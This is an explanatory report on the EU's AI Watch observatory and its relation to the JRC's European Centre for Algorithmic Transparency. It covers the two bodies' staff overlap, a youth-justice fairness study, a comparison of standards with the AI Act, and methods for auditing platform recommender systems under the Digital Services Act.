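# AI Watch, the JRC and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

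## What AI Watch and ECAT are

AI Watch was a European Commission service that monitored artificial intelligence (AI) in Europe from 2018 to 2022. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which the Commission opened in April 2023, studies the algorithms of the largest online platforms and search engines and helps the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, ran AI Watch and runs ECAT, both in partnership with the same policy department, and some JRC researchers worked for both. How far ECAT is a continuation of AI Watch depends first on what the Commission set each of them up to do.

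The JRC employs scientists at sites including Seville in Spain, Ispra in Italy and Brussels. It advises on policy but does not make it, and its reports carry a notice that their scientific output does not imply a policy position of the Commission. The partner department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), is responsible for the EU's digital policy. Since the DSA took effect, it has also enforced that law against the largest services.

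### AI Watch

In April 2018 the Commission published a European strategy on AI that aimed to increase public and private investment, prepare for the social and economic changes AI would bring, and establish an ethical and legal framework. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), drawn up with the member states, Norway and Switzerland, set out the details on 7 December. The plan set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private investment over the following decade, and encouraged every member state to write a national AI strategy by mid-2019. At the time, only France, Finland, Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom, which was still a member, had a strategy with its own budget.

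Judging progress towards such targets required figures that were comparable between countries. The Commission and the member states therefore undertook to agree during 2019, with the support of AI Watch, on common indicators for the uptake of AI and the success of the national strategies. In *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report*, Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues (2020) credit DG CONNECT with the idea of an observatory earlier that year, and thank two officials there, Juha Heikkilä and Cecile Huet, in particular. The JRC's Digital Economy Unit built the service. A steering group of member-state representatives met twice in 2019 to guide the work and help check information on national strategies.

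The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* page gives four subjects that the project monitored:

- the EU's industrial, technological and research capacity in AI;
- the policy initiatives of the member states;
- the uptake of AI and its technical development;
- the impact of AI.

The team needed a definition of AI before it could count anything. It started from the one written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the Commission. It then used language-processing software to extract the field's distinctive terms from a large body of AI literature, and read 55 documents containing definitions written between 1955 and 2019. This produced a short taxonomy and a list of keywords, which the JRC could use to find companies, universities and public bodies active in AI and to detect AI in neighbouring fields such as robotics. The products included an online dashboard of the worldwide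 AI landscape.

AI Watch also published reports on national AI strategies. It sorted policies under five headings (human capital, research and innovation, networking, regulation and infrastructure) so that governments could compare their plans. It shared this material with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and published the last edition of the reports in 2022. AI Watch also devised a method for estimating how much the EU invests in AI and first applied it to 2018. Desruelle and colleagues admit that this figure is particularly hard to establish. The 2021 AI Watch Index collected indicators on the global landscape, industry, research and development, technology and society.

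Most of this is the work of a statistical observatory. AI Watch used publications, budgets, policy documents and the results of AI systems on standard tests. Under the Coordinated Plan, it was to help measure progress, and none of the tasks that the JRC set for it in 2019 involved inspecting a company's systems for legal compliance. The JRC warns that the data in the national dashboards has not been updated since 2020.

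### Trustworthy AI

A smaller part of the work stood closer to what ECAT does now. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group set out seven requirements that an AI system should meet to deserve trust:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and step in when necessary;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency, which includes being able to trace and explain what a system did;
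- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability, meaning that someone answers for the system and its results.

The Commission encouraged companies and others to follow these guidelines, according to AI Watch's page on the subject, but could not penalise anyone for ignoring them. AI Watch and HUMAINT, a JRC research team on human behaviour and machine intelligence, developed methods for some of the seven, chiefly fairness, transparency and human oversight.

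The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 (the AI Watch page wrongly gives 2020). The Act turned some of the requirements into law. It takes a risk-based approach, banning some practices and allowing AI systems for certain high-risk uses in Europe only if they meet set requirements.

### The Digital Services Act

The DSA sorts online services largely by size, unlike the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The Commission proposed the DSA on 15 December 2020, and it entered into force on 16 November 2022. Its strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 33, which legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* reproduces, the Commission must adjust that threshold if the EU population rises or falls by 5% or more.

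A service that is large enough takes on the duties only after the Commission designates it. *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), a judgment concerning Amazon's online store, describes the early steps. On 17 February 2023, the deadline for publishing user numbers, Amazon stated on its websites that the store had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Five days later, the Commission sent Amazon its preliminary finding that the store met the requirements for designation.

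A designated service must identify, assess and reduce the systemic risks that arise from it, meaning risks to society at large. The European Commission's *DSA enforcement* (2023) gives as examples the amplification of illegal content and disinformation, effects on freedom of expression and the media, gender-based violence online, and harm to minors and to mental health. The first assessment is due within four months of designation, and an independent auditor examines the measures the company takes.

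The Commission supervises these duties itself, and can investigate companies and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Companies write their own risk assessments and know far more about their algorithms than the Commission's officials do, so without technical staff the Commission would have to take much of each assessment on trust.

### ECAT

The Commission responded by setting up its own centre, which Thierry Breton, then commissioner for the internal market, announced in July 2022, on the day the European Parliament adopted the DSA. Breton wrote in *Sneak peek* that teams in DG CONNECT would designate the platforms, monitor them and impose sanctions, and that specialists in data science and algorithms at the new centre would assist those teams.

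On 12 July 2022, a joint task force of the JRC and DG CONNECT presented the plan to a group of national experts, using slides titled *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (European Commission, 2022). The task force wanted to address, among other problems, the information gap between platforms and regulators, and the fact that companies design their systems alone while users have little say. Recruitment was to begin that September. In November, Mangin reported in *European Commission announces creation of European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency for DSA* that the centre would be based in Brussels and start work by the first quarter of 2023. The JRC instead inaugurated it in Seville on 18 April 2023. The Commission was then still studying the user numbers that companies had published and had not yet designated any platforms for ECAT to examine.

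The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is part of the JRC and works closely with DG CONNECT. The task force set three headings for ECAT's work in 2022, and ECAT's *About ECAT* (2026) still uses essentially the same ones.

Platform assessments and investigations are the part of ECAT's work most directly tied to the law. ECAT staff inspect algorithmic systems to support enforcement and run technical tests to find out how the systems behave. They also advise on how regulators and outside researchers can obtain data from platforms. At the launch, the European Commission added the task of analysing the transparency reports and risk assessments that companies submit.

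In its scientific research and foresight work, ECAT studies the long-term effects of algorithms on society, tries to identify and measure systemic risks, and develops methods for making algorithms fairer and more accountable. It concentrates on search and on recommender systems, which choose and order what a user sees. The research can also extend beyond platforms. In 2026, ECAT's news included a JRC study of how young people use and trust AI chatbots for emotional support and life advice.

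As part of its networking and community building work, ECAT exchanges findings with universities, civil society, industry and national authorities, and brings together researchers who use the platform data they can access under the DSA.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gave ECAT a further role. It created an office within DG CONNECT to help implement the AI Act, and its Article 5 instructs that office to work with ECAT on evaluating and testing general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. ECAT is thus involved in AI policy as well as in supervising platforms, although the DSA remains its stated reason for existing.

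### Dates, names and official accounts

The AI Watch project ended in 2022, at least three and a half months before ECAT's inauguration. The JRC does not give the month it ended. Planning for ECAT overlapped with AI Watch's final year, since the joint task force was at work by July 2022.

This sequence is less clear because the JRC kept the name AI Watch after the project ended, for a web portal covering all its research on AI. The portal's entry on ECAT, *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT)*, must date from between November 2022 and April 2023, because it describes the DSA as already in force and the centre as still in preparation. It presents ECAT as a new centre hosted by the JRC, with its own website, and does not suggest that ECAT was taking over from AI Watch.

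The portal was still called AI Watch in November 2025. By 6 March 2026 the Joint Research Centre (JRC) had rewritten its *About AI Watch* page to describe a "Scientific AI Hub", although another copy of the page with the same date kept AI Watch in its heading. The Hub gathers JRC research on the development and use of AI, its risks and its trustworthy adoption. By the end of June 2026 it also had the task of supporting the Commission's 2025 strategy for AI in science.

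The JRC has explicitly identified a successor to AI Watch once, in a text last updated on 22 May 2026 that calls AI Watch "the precursor to the Scientific AI Hub" and does not mention ECAT. The JRC now also monitors the adoption of AI in sectors such as education and research, and its *AI uptake* states that this work builds on the methods of AI Watch. Outside the JRC, the 2024 decision gave the AI Office the job of monitoring AI markets and technologies, which is close to part of AI Watch's old brief, though the decision does not mention AI Watch.

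Official accounts of ECAT's origins give less detail. The task force's July 2022 slides do not mention AI Watch. A JRC timeline on the AI Watch site lists the launch of AI Watch under 2018 and of ECAT under 2023 without connecting them. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Joint Research Centre JRC 2023 highlights report* describes ECAT as "a new branch of the JRC", which fits a newly created body better than a renamed service. ECAT's home page links to the JRC's activities on trustworthy AI, but only as related content.

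The April 2023 announcement of ECAT's launch comes closest to linking it to AI Watch. In it, the European Commission wrote that JRC researchers at ECAT would build on their "longstanding expertise" in AI, which had already contributed to the AI Act, the Coordinated Plan and the plan's 2021 revision. The Commission did not name AI Watch. But AI Watch originated in the same Coordinated Plan and was the JRC's main AI service when the revision appeared so, judging by the dates and subject matter, some of this expertise very probably came from it.

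## The staff who worked for both

The HUMAINT team is the clearest link between the staff of AI Watch and the staff of ECAT. It studied trustworthy AI for AI Watch and now belongs to the Algorithmic Transparency Unit, the part of the JRC that runs ECAT. ECAT also hired many other people, and its head came from outside HUMAINT.

### HUMAINT

Emilia Gómez, who leads HUMAINT, is a telecommunications engineer with a doctorate in computer science. Before she joined the JRC in 2018, she worked mainly on music, developing algorithms that support listening and creative work. According to the JRC's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, the team began as a project in the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies, where JRC staff and outside researchers studied how intelligent machines affect human behaviour.

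The project held its first workshop on 5 and 6 March 2018 in Barcelona, at Universitat Pompeu Fabra, where Gómez also teaches. The participants worked in fields including neuroscience, web mining and music technology. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC* describes their main task as producing a research roadmap on human and machine intelligence, covering the effect of algorithms on thinking and decisions and the need for evaluation and regulation. The team was therefore considering the regulation of algorithms five years before ECAT opened, though only as a subject for research.

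The OECD's speaker biography *Emilia Gomez Gutiérrez*, written when HUMAINT was still in the Centre for Advanced Studies, states that the programme "contributes to the AI WATCH initiative". HUMAINT remained a separate project from AI Watch, but the two did joint research on particular uses of AI, among which AI Watch lists criminal justice, medicine, robots that interact with children, facial analysis, self-driving vehicles and music. They also measured bias by gender and age, including in the AI research community.

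Later notices place the same team in ECAT. CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, describes Gómez's team as contributing to the AI Act and the DSA "as part of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency". A news item on the AI Watch portal calls her a team leader in the Algorithmic Transparency Unit. Neither notice gives the date of the move, but together with the OECD biography they show that HUMAINT kept its name and leader while the policy work it supported changed.

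### Two lists of authors

Two publications make it possible to follow individual researchers. In January 2023, shortly after the AI Watch project ended, the Joint Research Centre published *AI Watch: Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update*, which compares technical standards from the IEEE, an engineering association, with the proposed AI Act. It has ten authors. On 9 February 2024, ten months after ECAT's launch, Gomez Gutierrez, Soler Garrido and colleagues (2024) published the first issue of a periodical named after the centre, *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT): Issue 1, 2024*. It also has ten authors, and six people signed both:

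- On both lists: Emilia Gómez, Josep Soler Garrido, Isabelle Hupont, David Fernández Llorca, Delia Fano Yela and Cecilia Panigutti.
- On the AI Watch report only: Songül Tolan, Vasiliki Charisi, Henrik Junklewitz and Ronan Hamon.
- On the ECAT issue only: Marina Escobar Planas, Lorenzo Porcaro, Arianna Sala and João Vinagre.

At least six researchers published under AI Watch's name and, about a year later, under ECAT's. This is stronger evidence than a biography because it covers a group and comes from the JRC's own publication records.

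The true overlap may be larger. Escobar Planas, Porcaro and Vinagre all appear on AI Watch's page about trustworthy AI as co-authors with Gómez and Hupont. But the JRC kept adding to that page after the project ended, and it now includes an event from May 2025. The page therefore links the three to HUMAINT but doesn't show that they worked for AI Watch before 2023. A name missing from the first ECAT issue also doesn't show that the person had left. Tolan and Charisi, who had also published with Gómez and Hupont, may have moved to other work or just had no part in that issue.

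Later issues show that these author lists are a poor record of staff. Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024) alone wrote the November issue, and the same two signed Issue 6 in June 2025, when the unit had more than 30 employees. Neither is an author of the standardisation report, so anyone who compared it with Issue 6 would find no shared staff.

The overlap with ECAT also depends on which AI Watch report is chosen. A high overlap is to be expected for a report on standards for trustworthy AI, because the subject was close to HUMAINT's own research. AI Watch staff also wrote about national strategies and AI in public services, and those who did may not have moved. The Digital Economy Unit, which had built AI Watch, continued as a unit separate from ECAT in the same JRC directorate. The evidence supports the transfer of a research group that had contributed to AI Watch, not of AI Watch's staff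 as a whole.

### Recruitment and leadership

ECAT began hiring before it opened. In November 2022 the news site Innovation Origins reported that the Commission planned a team of 30 experts and had hired ten. It wanted the other 20 to know programming languages, AI, internet security and the algorithms that online services use. The following month the Law Society Gazette, in *European Commission to set up algorithmic transparency unit* (2022), reported a recruitment campaign, with a deadline of 9 January 2023, for specialists in data science and in the design and auditing of algorithms; AI Watch's tasks had not required auditing experience.

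Technology Times reported that the advertisements drew more than 500 applications and that ECAT was planned to have 30 to 40 staff. ECAT had reached that range by late 2024, when a reporter visited the Seville office for FedScoop's *Europe's fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges* and found 35 full-time employees. The article also mentions the difficulty of competing with private-sector salaries. Clara Helming of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies algorithms and democracy, told FedScoop that ECAT's staff seemed to be made up of former academics. Her outsider's impression is consistent with ECAT having absorbed a research team.

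In a May 2025 talk in Toledo, *Aportación científica a las políticas europeas*, ECAT's head, Pena Fernández (2025), gave a slightly higher figure of 37 staff, of 11 nationalities, working in Seville, Ispra and Brussels. His count covers the whole Algorithmic Transparency Unit, including HUMAINT, so the number who work on the DSA alone must be lower.

If the ten early hires included everyone who came from HUMAINT, at least 27 of the 37 people in the unit joined after November 2022. Innovation Origins does not identify the ten, though, and if HUMAINT's researchers came in addition to them, the share of newcomers was smaller. If the six authors who signed both publications were all still there in 2025, they made up about a sixth of the unit.

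A newer headcount is hard to find. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), on the cost of enforcing the DSA in 2025, does not give the size of ECAT. It lists 80 new staff for DSA work that year, but none of them joined the JRC: 54 went to DG CONNECT and 26 to the Commission's offices in the member states.

The same series of reports shows what DG CONNECT paid for ECAT's help with investigations and enforcement. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) puts the agreement for 2024 at €7 million, and the figure for 2025 was €1 million. For November 2022 to December 2023, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) gives only a total of €15.03 million for agreements within the Commission, including two with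 the JRC on risk assessment and algorithmic expertise. The reports do not explain the fall in 2025. The unit had about as many staff in May 2025 as in late 2024, so the payments are a poor guide to its size.

Since 2024 this money has come from the annual fee that the Commission charges very large platforms and search engines. The fee pays for supervision under the DSA, so other funds presumably pay for the unit's work on the AI Act.

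Alberto Pena Fernández took charge of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) on 1 May 2023, less than two weeks after its inauguration, and ECAT still listed him as head of unit in August 2026. He is a systems engineer who had spent 34 years in the private sector and at the Commission. ECAT's research team was already established, but his published biographies do not mention any earlier role in AI Watch or HUMAINT.

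In a 2023 interview with Periódico Avenida, Pena gave two reasons for choosing Seville. Scientists there had been analysing AI for quite some time and had built up knowledge, and the Commission saw an opportunity to work with the local authorities, who wanted to develop a technology hub in the area. He did not name AI Watch or HUMAINT, but HUMAINT's work in Seville fits his description. He added that the centre also worked on analysing and monitoring AI, which sounds much like AI Watch's task. However, he was answering a question about ChatGPT, and ECAT's later descriptions of its activities do not list the general monitoring of AI.

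### The DSA and the AI Act in one unit

People use the name ECAT in two ways. ECAT's own website describes a centre devoted mainly to the DSA. In CERRE's *Alberto Pena*, a biography published by a Brussels think tank, ECAT is another name for the Algorithmic Transparency Unit, which supports both the DSA and the AI Act. Pena used the name in this wider sense in his 2025 talk. He said ECAT's mission was both to help apply the DSA and to study algorithms to inform EU digital policy, particularly the AI Act.

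For the DSA, the unit examines platforms and advises on the detailed rules that supplement the law, such as those on independent audits and on counting a service's users.

Its work on the AI Act includes advice on terminology. AI Watch had defined AI for statistical purposes, but a law needs a definition that settles which systems it covers. Pena's unit has written reports on AI terminology, generative AI and high-risk systems, and has worked on AI terms for a joint EU-US roadmap. It has also examined applications such as facial recognition to help determine how risky they are and what regulation they need.

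The unit also compares international technical standards with the AI Act to find out where they agree. The Act sets out its requirements in general terms, and standards supply the detail that developers need. When a developer follows a standard that the EU has recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding legal requirement. The standards the unit compares include ISO/IEC 42001, which deals with how an organisation manages its AI systems. The 2023 AI Watch report made the same kind of comparison with IEEE standards, and at least some of its authors were by then working under ECAT's name.

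The unit also supports the AI Office. The Joint Research Centre's *Transparency & oversight* describes some of the JRC's contributions to this work. In November 2025, JRC researchers were examining methods for benchmarking AI (standard tests of what a model can do) and ways to categorise general-purpose models. The JRC and the AI Office had also co-written a paper in *Science* on how to keep evaluations of AI risk proportionate. The JRC does not say which unit worked on each project, but Pena lists the evaluation of general-purpose models among his unit's research topics.

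His other topics for the AI Act include gender diversity and discrimination, automated driving, and AI in culture, with copyright as an example. All of them continue subjects that AI Watch and HUMAINT had studied together. Pena also kept a slide on the seven requirements for trustworthy AI in the supporting material for his talk. This part of AI Watch's research clearly continued in the Algorithmic Transparency Unit, most likely because HUMAINT moved there.

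In a statement to FedScoop in late 2024, ECAT said that its research had informed policymakers "at every stage" of the AI Act's development. The Commission had proposed the Act two years before ECAT opened, so the claim makes sense only if ECAT includes work that its researchers or their JRC colleagues did during AI Watch's years.

Recent job advertisements show how the unit now divides its work. Magnet.me's *FGIV* (2026), a copy of a JRC vacancy notice, describes HUMAINT as one of the unit's teams. HUMAINT does research for EU policy on AI with DG CONNECT and the Commission's department for research and innovation. EU Bubble Jobs' *Joint Research Centre is hiring a Scientific Project Officer*, which reproduces another JRC notice, describes a separate team for DSA enforcement. Its members design experiments on platforms, request technical information from companies and produce evidence that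 may be used in infringement cases. Both teams accept candidates with a doctorate or three years' experience, but the enforcement team looks for applied data scientists who can build and maintain software.

The division is not strict. The Joint Research Centre's *Open vacancy for researcher in trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a post in Seville that combines the evaluation of AI models with work on recommender systems and the protection of minors, two subjects central to the DSA. The researcher would need to know about fairness, transparency and human oversight, requirements that HUMAINT had worked on for AI Watch. Helming criticised ECAT's research output but thought it helpful that such researchers worked in the same building as the people supporting investigations of platforms.

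## From assessing AI systems to auditing platforms

AI Watch and HUMAINT mostly studied AI systems outside the services that used them, working with stored data or published documents. Enforcing the DSA requires evidence of how algorithms behave while people are using them. Researchers obtain that evidence through algorithm audits, a method that began outside the JRC.

### Methods for trustworthy AI

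AI Watch developed its methods for fairness, transparency and human oversight on particular uses of AI, such as facial analysis, criminal justice and music. Bias by gender or age can enter a system through its data. For instance, a facial-analysis system trained on photographs with few older faces may make more mistakes with older people. A music recommender can recommend too few women artists for a similar reason.

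HUMAINT combined machine learning and statistics with studies of human behaviour. It also published its data, code and research protocols so that others could repeat the work, according to Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues (2021), in *HUMAINT*.

### A study of youth justice in Catalonia

One HUMAINT study concerned the risk that young offenders will commit another crime. Professionals in Catalonia assess this risk with SAVRY, a structured questionnaire. They rate 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high, record whether six protective factors are present, and then give their own overall judgement. In *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (2019), Tolan, Miron and colleagues tested whether machine learning could predict reoffending better and whether it would treat groups equally.

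Their data covered 4,753 people who had finished a sentence in the Catalan youth justice system in 2010, for crimes committed between the ages of 12 and 17. For the comparison, the researchers used the 855 who had a SAVRY assessment and checked which of them had reoffended by the end of 2015. They trained seven kinds of model on the SAVRY answers, on demographic details and criminal history, or on both.

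Accuracy here is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The sum of the SAVRY ratings scored 0.64, the professionals' overall judgement 0.66, and the best models 0.71.

The main fairness test compared groups' false positive rates, meaning the share of people in each group who did not reoffend but were wrongly labelled high risk, out of all those in the group who did not reoffend. Foreigners who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as Spaniards who did not reoffend to get this wrong label from the models. The SAVRY sum treated foreigners and Spaniards much more evenly, although it too produced a disparity for people of Maghrebi (North African) origin.

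To find the cause, the team looked at which inputs influenced the predictions most. For one of the two best models, a logistic regression, they could read the weights directly. For the other, a neural network, they used LIME, which approximates a complex model's behaviour around each individual case with a simpler model. In both models, demographics and criminal history outweighed the SAVRY answers.

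Even models that used only the SAVRY answers, and so had no data on nationality, produced a marked disparity for Maghrebi defendants. This is partly because 46% of foreigners in these data reoffended, against 32% of Spaniards, and when such rates differ, no imperfect predictor can satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once. The rates may also misrepresent actual reoffending, because the study counted rearrests and the police may watch some groups more closely.

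A small gain in accuracy therefore came with a large loss of fairness between nationalities. The result is also relevant to human oversight, because the professionals were only slightly less accurate than the best models and their judgements showed smaller disparities by nationality. But the researchers trained these models themselves and ran them on old records, so the study could not show how a court would use the predictions or how defendants would fare as a result.

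### Comparing standards with the AI Act

In its January 2023 standardisation report, the Joint Research Centre compared eight IEEE documents with the proposed AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which included risk management, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Five of the documents were standards, and three were sets of criteria for certifying a system's accountability, transparency or freedom from bias.

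Two experts read each document separately and completed the same questionnaire. They then met to agree on a score between 0 and 1 for each legal requirement, based on how much of it the document covered and in what depth. Other experts compared the most relevant documents with work by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The scores were approximate, and the authors advised readers not to rely on them alone.

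They found three of the standards especially useful:

- IEEE 7000, on ethical concerns in system design, could support risk management because it turns values into product requirements that a developer can trace and test. It concentrates on the early stages of design, however, and leaves the choice of values open, so a company could follow it without addressing the risks that matter under the Act.
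- IEEE P7001, on transparency, could help with human oversight and with keeping records for investigating incidents. Its highest levels call for explanations that developers may be unable to provide.
- IEEE P7003, on algorithmic bias, offered a broad catalogue of sources of bias and was further advanced than the equivalent ISO/IEC specification.

P7001 and P7003 were still drafts. The report was also cautious about explainable AI techniques such as LIME. Some methods give different explanations of the same decision on different runs, and an explanation may not reflect how the system reached its answer. The report considered these techniques more useful to developers looking for faults than to the people overseeing a system.

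### What an algorithm audit is

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising and minors on TikTok, gives a common definition of an algorithm audit: a systematic assessment of the harm an algorithmic system may do to people's rights and interests, which also identifies the features or situations that cause it.

The JRC's fullest account of the subject is *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela et al., 2025), a literature review presented at the FAccT conference in Athens in June 2025. Three of its five authors had also worked on the AI Watch standards report. The review distinguishes studies of models, which examine a system's properties and performance in controlled conditions, from the audits it covers, which examine risks from a model that is already part of a digital service.

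The difference matters because a platform's effect depends on more than its model. A recommender may perform well on stored data and still lead some users towards harmful videos once it responds to their clicks, new uploads and the app's layout.

Social scientists had long run field experiments to reveal discrimination, and Christian Sandvig and colleagues adapted the idea to audit online platforms. Auditors have since used it to test for other harms. Most published methods assume that the auditor has no access to the company's code or internal data. The yearly compliance audit under the DSA has a wider purpose but may include such tests.

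For the review, the team searched two academic databases and followed up references, which produced 300 studies. They screened these for relevance, read an initial 40 in full, and then added others that those papers cited. They acknowledge that this was less comprehensive than a systematic review. The review covers methods published by others. It leaves out platforms' internal audits and does not describe how ECAT handles a case.

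Earlier surveys grouped audits by how researchers collected their data. Panigutti and colleagues group them by purpose, so that each type can be matched to duties in the DSA.

### Four ways to design an audit

A risk-uncovering study starts when someone notices a problem that nobody was looking for. Users or journalists form an idea of what the algorithm is doing, test it, and publish what they find. On Booking.com, users noticed that the site seemed to inflate low review scores. They submitted different scores to see what happened, then changed how they wrote reviews to warn others. The evidence from such studies ranges from anecdotes to systematic investigations. It is useful for Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which cover assessing and reducing systemic risks, because an auditor can check whether a company's risk assessment deals with a problem that users have already exposed.

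Reverse engineering shows what drives an algorithm's behaviour. The researcher chooses a feature, forms a hypothesis, changes one input while holding other influences constant, and tests statistically whether the output changes. In a "black-box" study the researcher sees only inputs and outputs. A "grey-box" researcher also knows something about the internal process, which helps to locate the cause. Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman used pairs of matching TikTok profiles to study the effects of language, location and engagement with videos. They found that following an account had the strongest influence on what the app recommended.

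This kind of quantitative evidence helps check a company's transparency. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems, and an experiment can test whether the statement is true. Researchers can also check whether the non-profiling option required by Article 38 is free of personalisation, or whether advertising to minors complies with Article 28.

In an interface design study, the researcher picks an element on the screen, identifies the actions it makes easy, and judges their likely consequences through expert assessment, interviews or laboratory observation. In one study of YouTube's comment section, users could post anonymously, downvotes did not cancel upvotes, and the comments with the most engagement rose to the top. The researchers concluded that this rewarded provocative comments and so encouraged more of them. ECAT's *Auditing the Algorithms*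 (2025) also lists features that may stimulate addictive behaviour as a possible subject. The evidence from these studies is mainly qualitative. It can help a company or an auditor identify design risks under Articles 34 and 35, but measuring the size of an effect usually requires a further study.

Researchers get that figure from a risk-measuring study. They tie a specific harm to a systemic risk in the DSA, state a hypothesis, and decide what to measure and which other influences to control. After collecting the data, they may need to label it, for example by deciding which videos contain misinformation, before running statistical tests. Eslam Hussein and colleagues used automated accounts with different watch histories to test how watch history affected the number of misleading videos YouTube recommended. Researchers can also analyse past data without interacting with the service. The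 results can show whether a company has assessed a risk properly under Article 34, or whether its remedy under Article 35 has worked.

The designs often build on one another. A newspaper may discover that an app shows teenagers harmful videos, reverse engineering may identify watch time as a cause, and a risk-measuring study may then show how much difference watch time makes.

### Collecting the data

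Panigutti and colleagues treat data collection as a separate choice, since the same design can use several sources. They describe six methods available to researchers without internal access:

- An API, a channel through which software requests data from a service, gives researchers material in a standard form. The company decides what it includes, and several companies have restricted access.
- Web scraping copies information directly from public pages. It may break the service's terms, and the software needs attention whenever the page layout changes.
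- Data donation comes from real users who agree to share their records. Volunteers may not resemble other users, and researchers must protect their privacy.
- Surveys and interviews reveal how people experience a service, but say little about how the algorithm works, and people may misreport their own behaviour.
- Sock-puppet accounts imitate users under the researcher's control. They allow precise experiments, though a script may behave unlike any real person.
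- Carrier-puppet accounts also publish material, such as advertisements, and can therefore affect real users.

Most of the studies in the review combined methods. The DSA has since opened further routes to platform data.

### An example with matched accounts

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether watching dieting videos to the end leads a video platform to recommend more videos about extreme weight loss. The auditor creates four accounts with the same stated age, country and language, and runs them at the same hours on identical phones. Account A plays every dieting video to the end. Account B skips each one after two seconds but otherwise behaves like A. Accounts C and D, the control pair, both behave like B.

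After a week, reviewers who do not know which account received which video label 500 recommendations from each. All the numbers below are fictional.

| Account | Response to dieting videos | Extreme weight-loss videos out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Watches to the end | 60 | 12.0% |
| B | Skips | 20 | 4.0% |
| C (control) | Skips | 22 | 4.4% |
| D (control) | Skips | 17 | 3.4% |

The gap between A and B is 8 percentage points. C and D behaved identically but still differ by 1 point, which gives a first idea of how much the recommendations vary by chance. If C and D had differed by 7 points, chance could have explained most of the gap between A and B.

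One control pair is not enough to measure chance variation reliably, so the auditor repeats the experiment. Suppose that over 20 rounds the gap between A and B ranges from 5 to 10 points, while the control gap never exceeds 2. The auditor can then be fairly confident that finishing the videos changes the recommendations. The experiment does not show how many real teenagers watch this way or whether the videos harm them. Answering those questions would take data from actual users and health research.

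### What carried over

The logic of measuring fairness changed little between assessing AI systems and auditing platforms. The Catalan study compared how often models wrongly labelled people in different groups. Panigutti and colleagues describe an audit of YouTube that compared moderation of comments on left-leaning and right-leaning videos, controlling for hate speech and engagement. Both tested whether a system treats comparable cases differently, although the audit was limited to what YouTube made visible.

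The link with explainability is weaker. LIME and reverse engineering are both used to find the inputs that drive a result, but a researcher using LIME can query a model thousands of times, whereas an outside auditor has to use accounts on a service that keeps changing. Panigutti and colleagues accordingly describe fairness research and explainable AI as fields related to auditing, and trace auditing itself to social science.

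The AI Watch work on trustworthy AI had no clear counterpart to experiments on live services, the study of interfaces or the use of the DSA's categories of systemic risk. Research on recommender systems continues the earlier work most directly. HUMAINT had studied AI in music, and the unit now applies similar expertise to video platforms.

Its best-known recent result is a way to limit the share of unwanted videos in a user's recommendations. JRC researchers and Italian partners developed it in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). ACM RecSys lists the paper as the best full paper at its 2025 conference on recommender systems (*RecSys Best Paper Awards*).

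The researchers began with a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and selected 7,601 users who had flagged at least one video as unwanted or reported it. More than 95% of them had flagged fewer than 1% of the videos they saw. About 8% were shown a video again after flagging it. Users watched about the same proportion of a flagged video as of other videos, so a platform cannot assume that people want to see everything they watch.

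The method works on top of an existing recommender, without retraining it. Someone first sets a limit, written α, on the average share of unwanted videos. The system then removes videos whose relevance score falls below a threshold. To choose the threshold, it tries different values on *n* past cases and measures the average share of unwanted videos, *R*, that remains. It takes the lowest threshold at which

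*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The extra term allows for the limited number of past cases. With 999 cases and a 5% limit, for example, the measured share must be at most about 4.9%. If new cases resemble the old ones, and raising the threshold never increases the share of unwanted videos, the average for new users will stay within the limit.

A strict threshold can leave too few videos to recommend, so the team filled the gaps with videos the user had already watched for some time without flagging. In tests on Kuaishou data, the method met its targets, and replacing videos preserved ranking quality better than removing them. The method missed its targets when the team reused old videos without checking how long the user had watched them.

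ECAT (2025) announced that the method reduced unwanted content "without compromising accuracy", but the paper reports that ranking quality fell somewhat and that the system missed more of the videos users would have found relevant. The guarantee applies to the average, so an individual user may see more unwanted videos than the limit allows. De Toni and colleagues also warn that people who flag many videos have a disproportionate effect on the threshold for everyone, and that repeating familiar content could increase polarisation.

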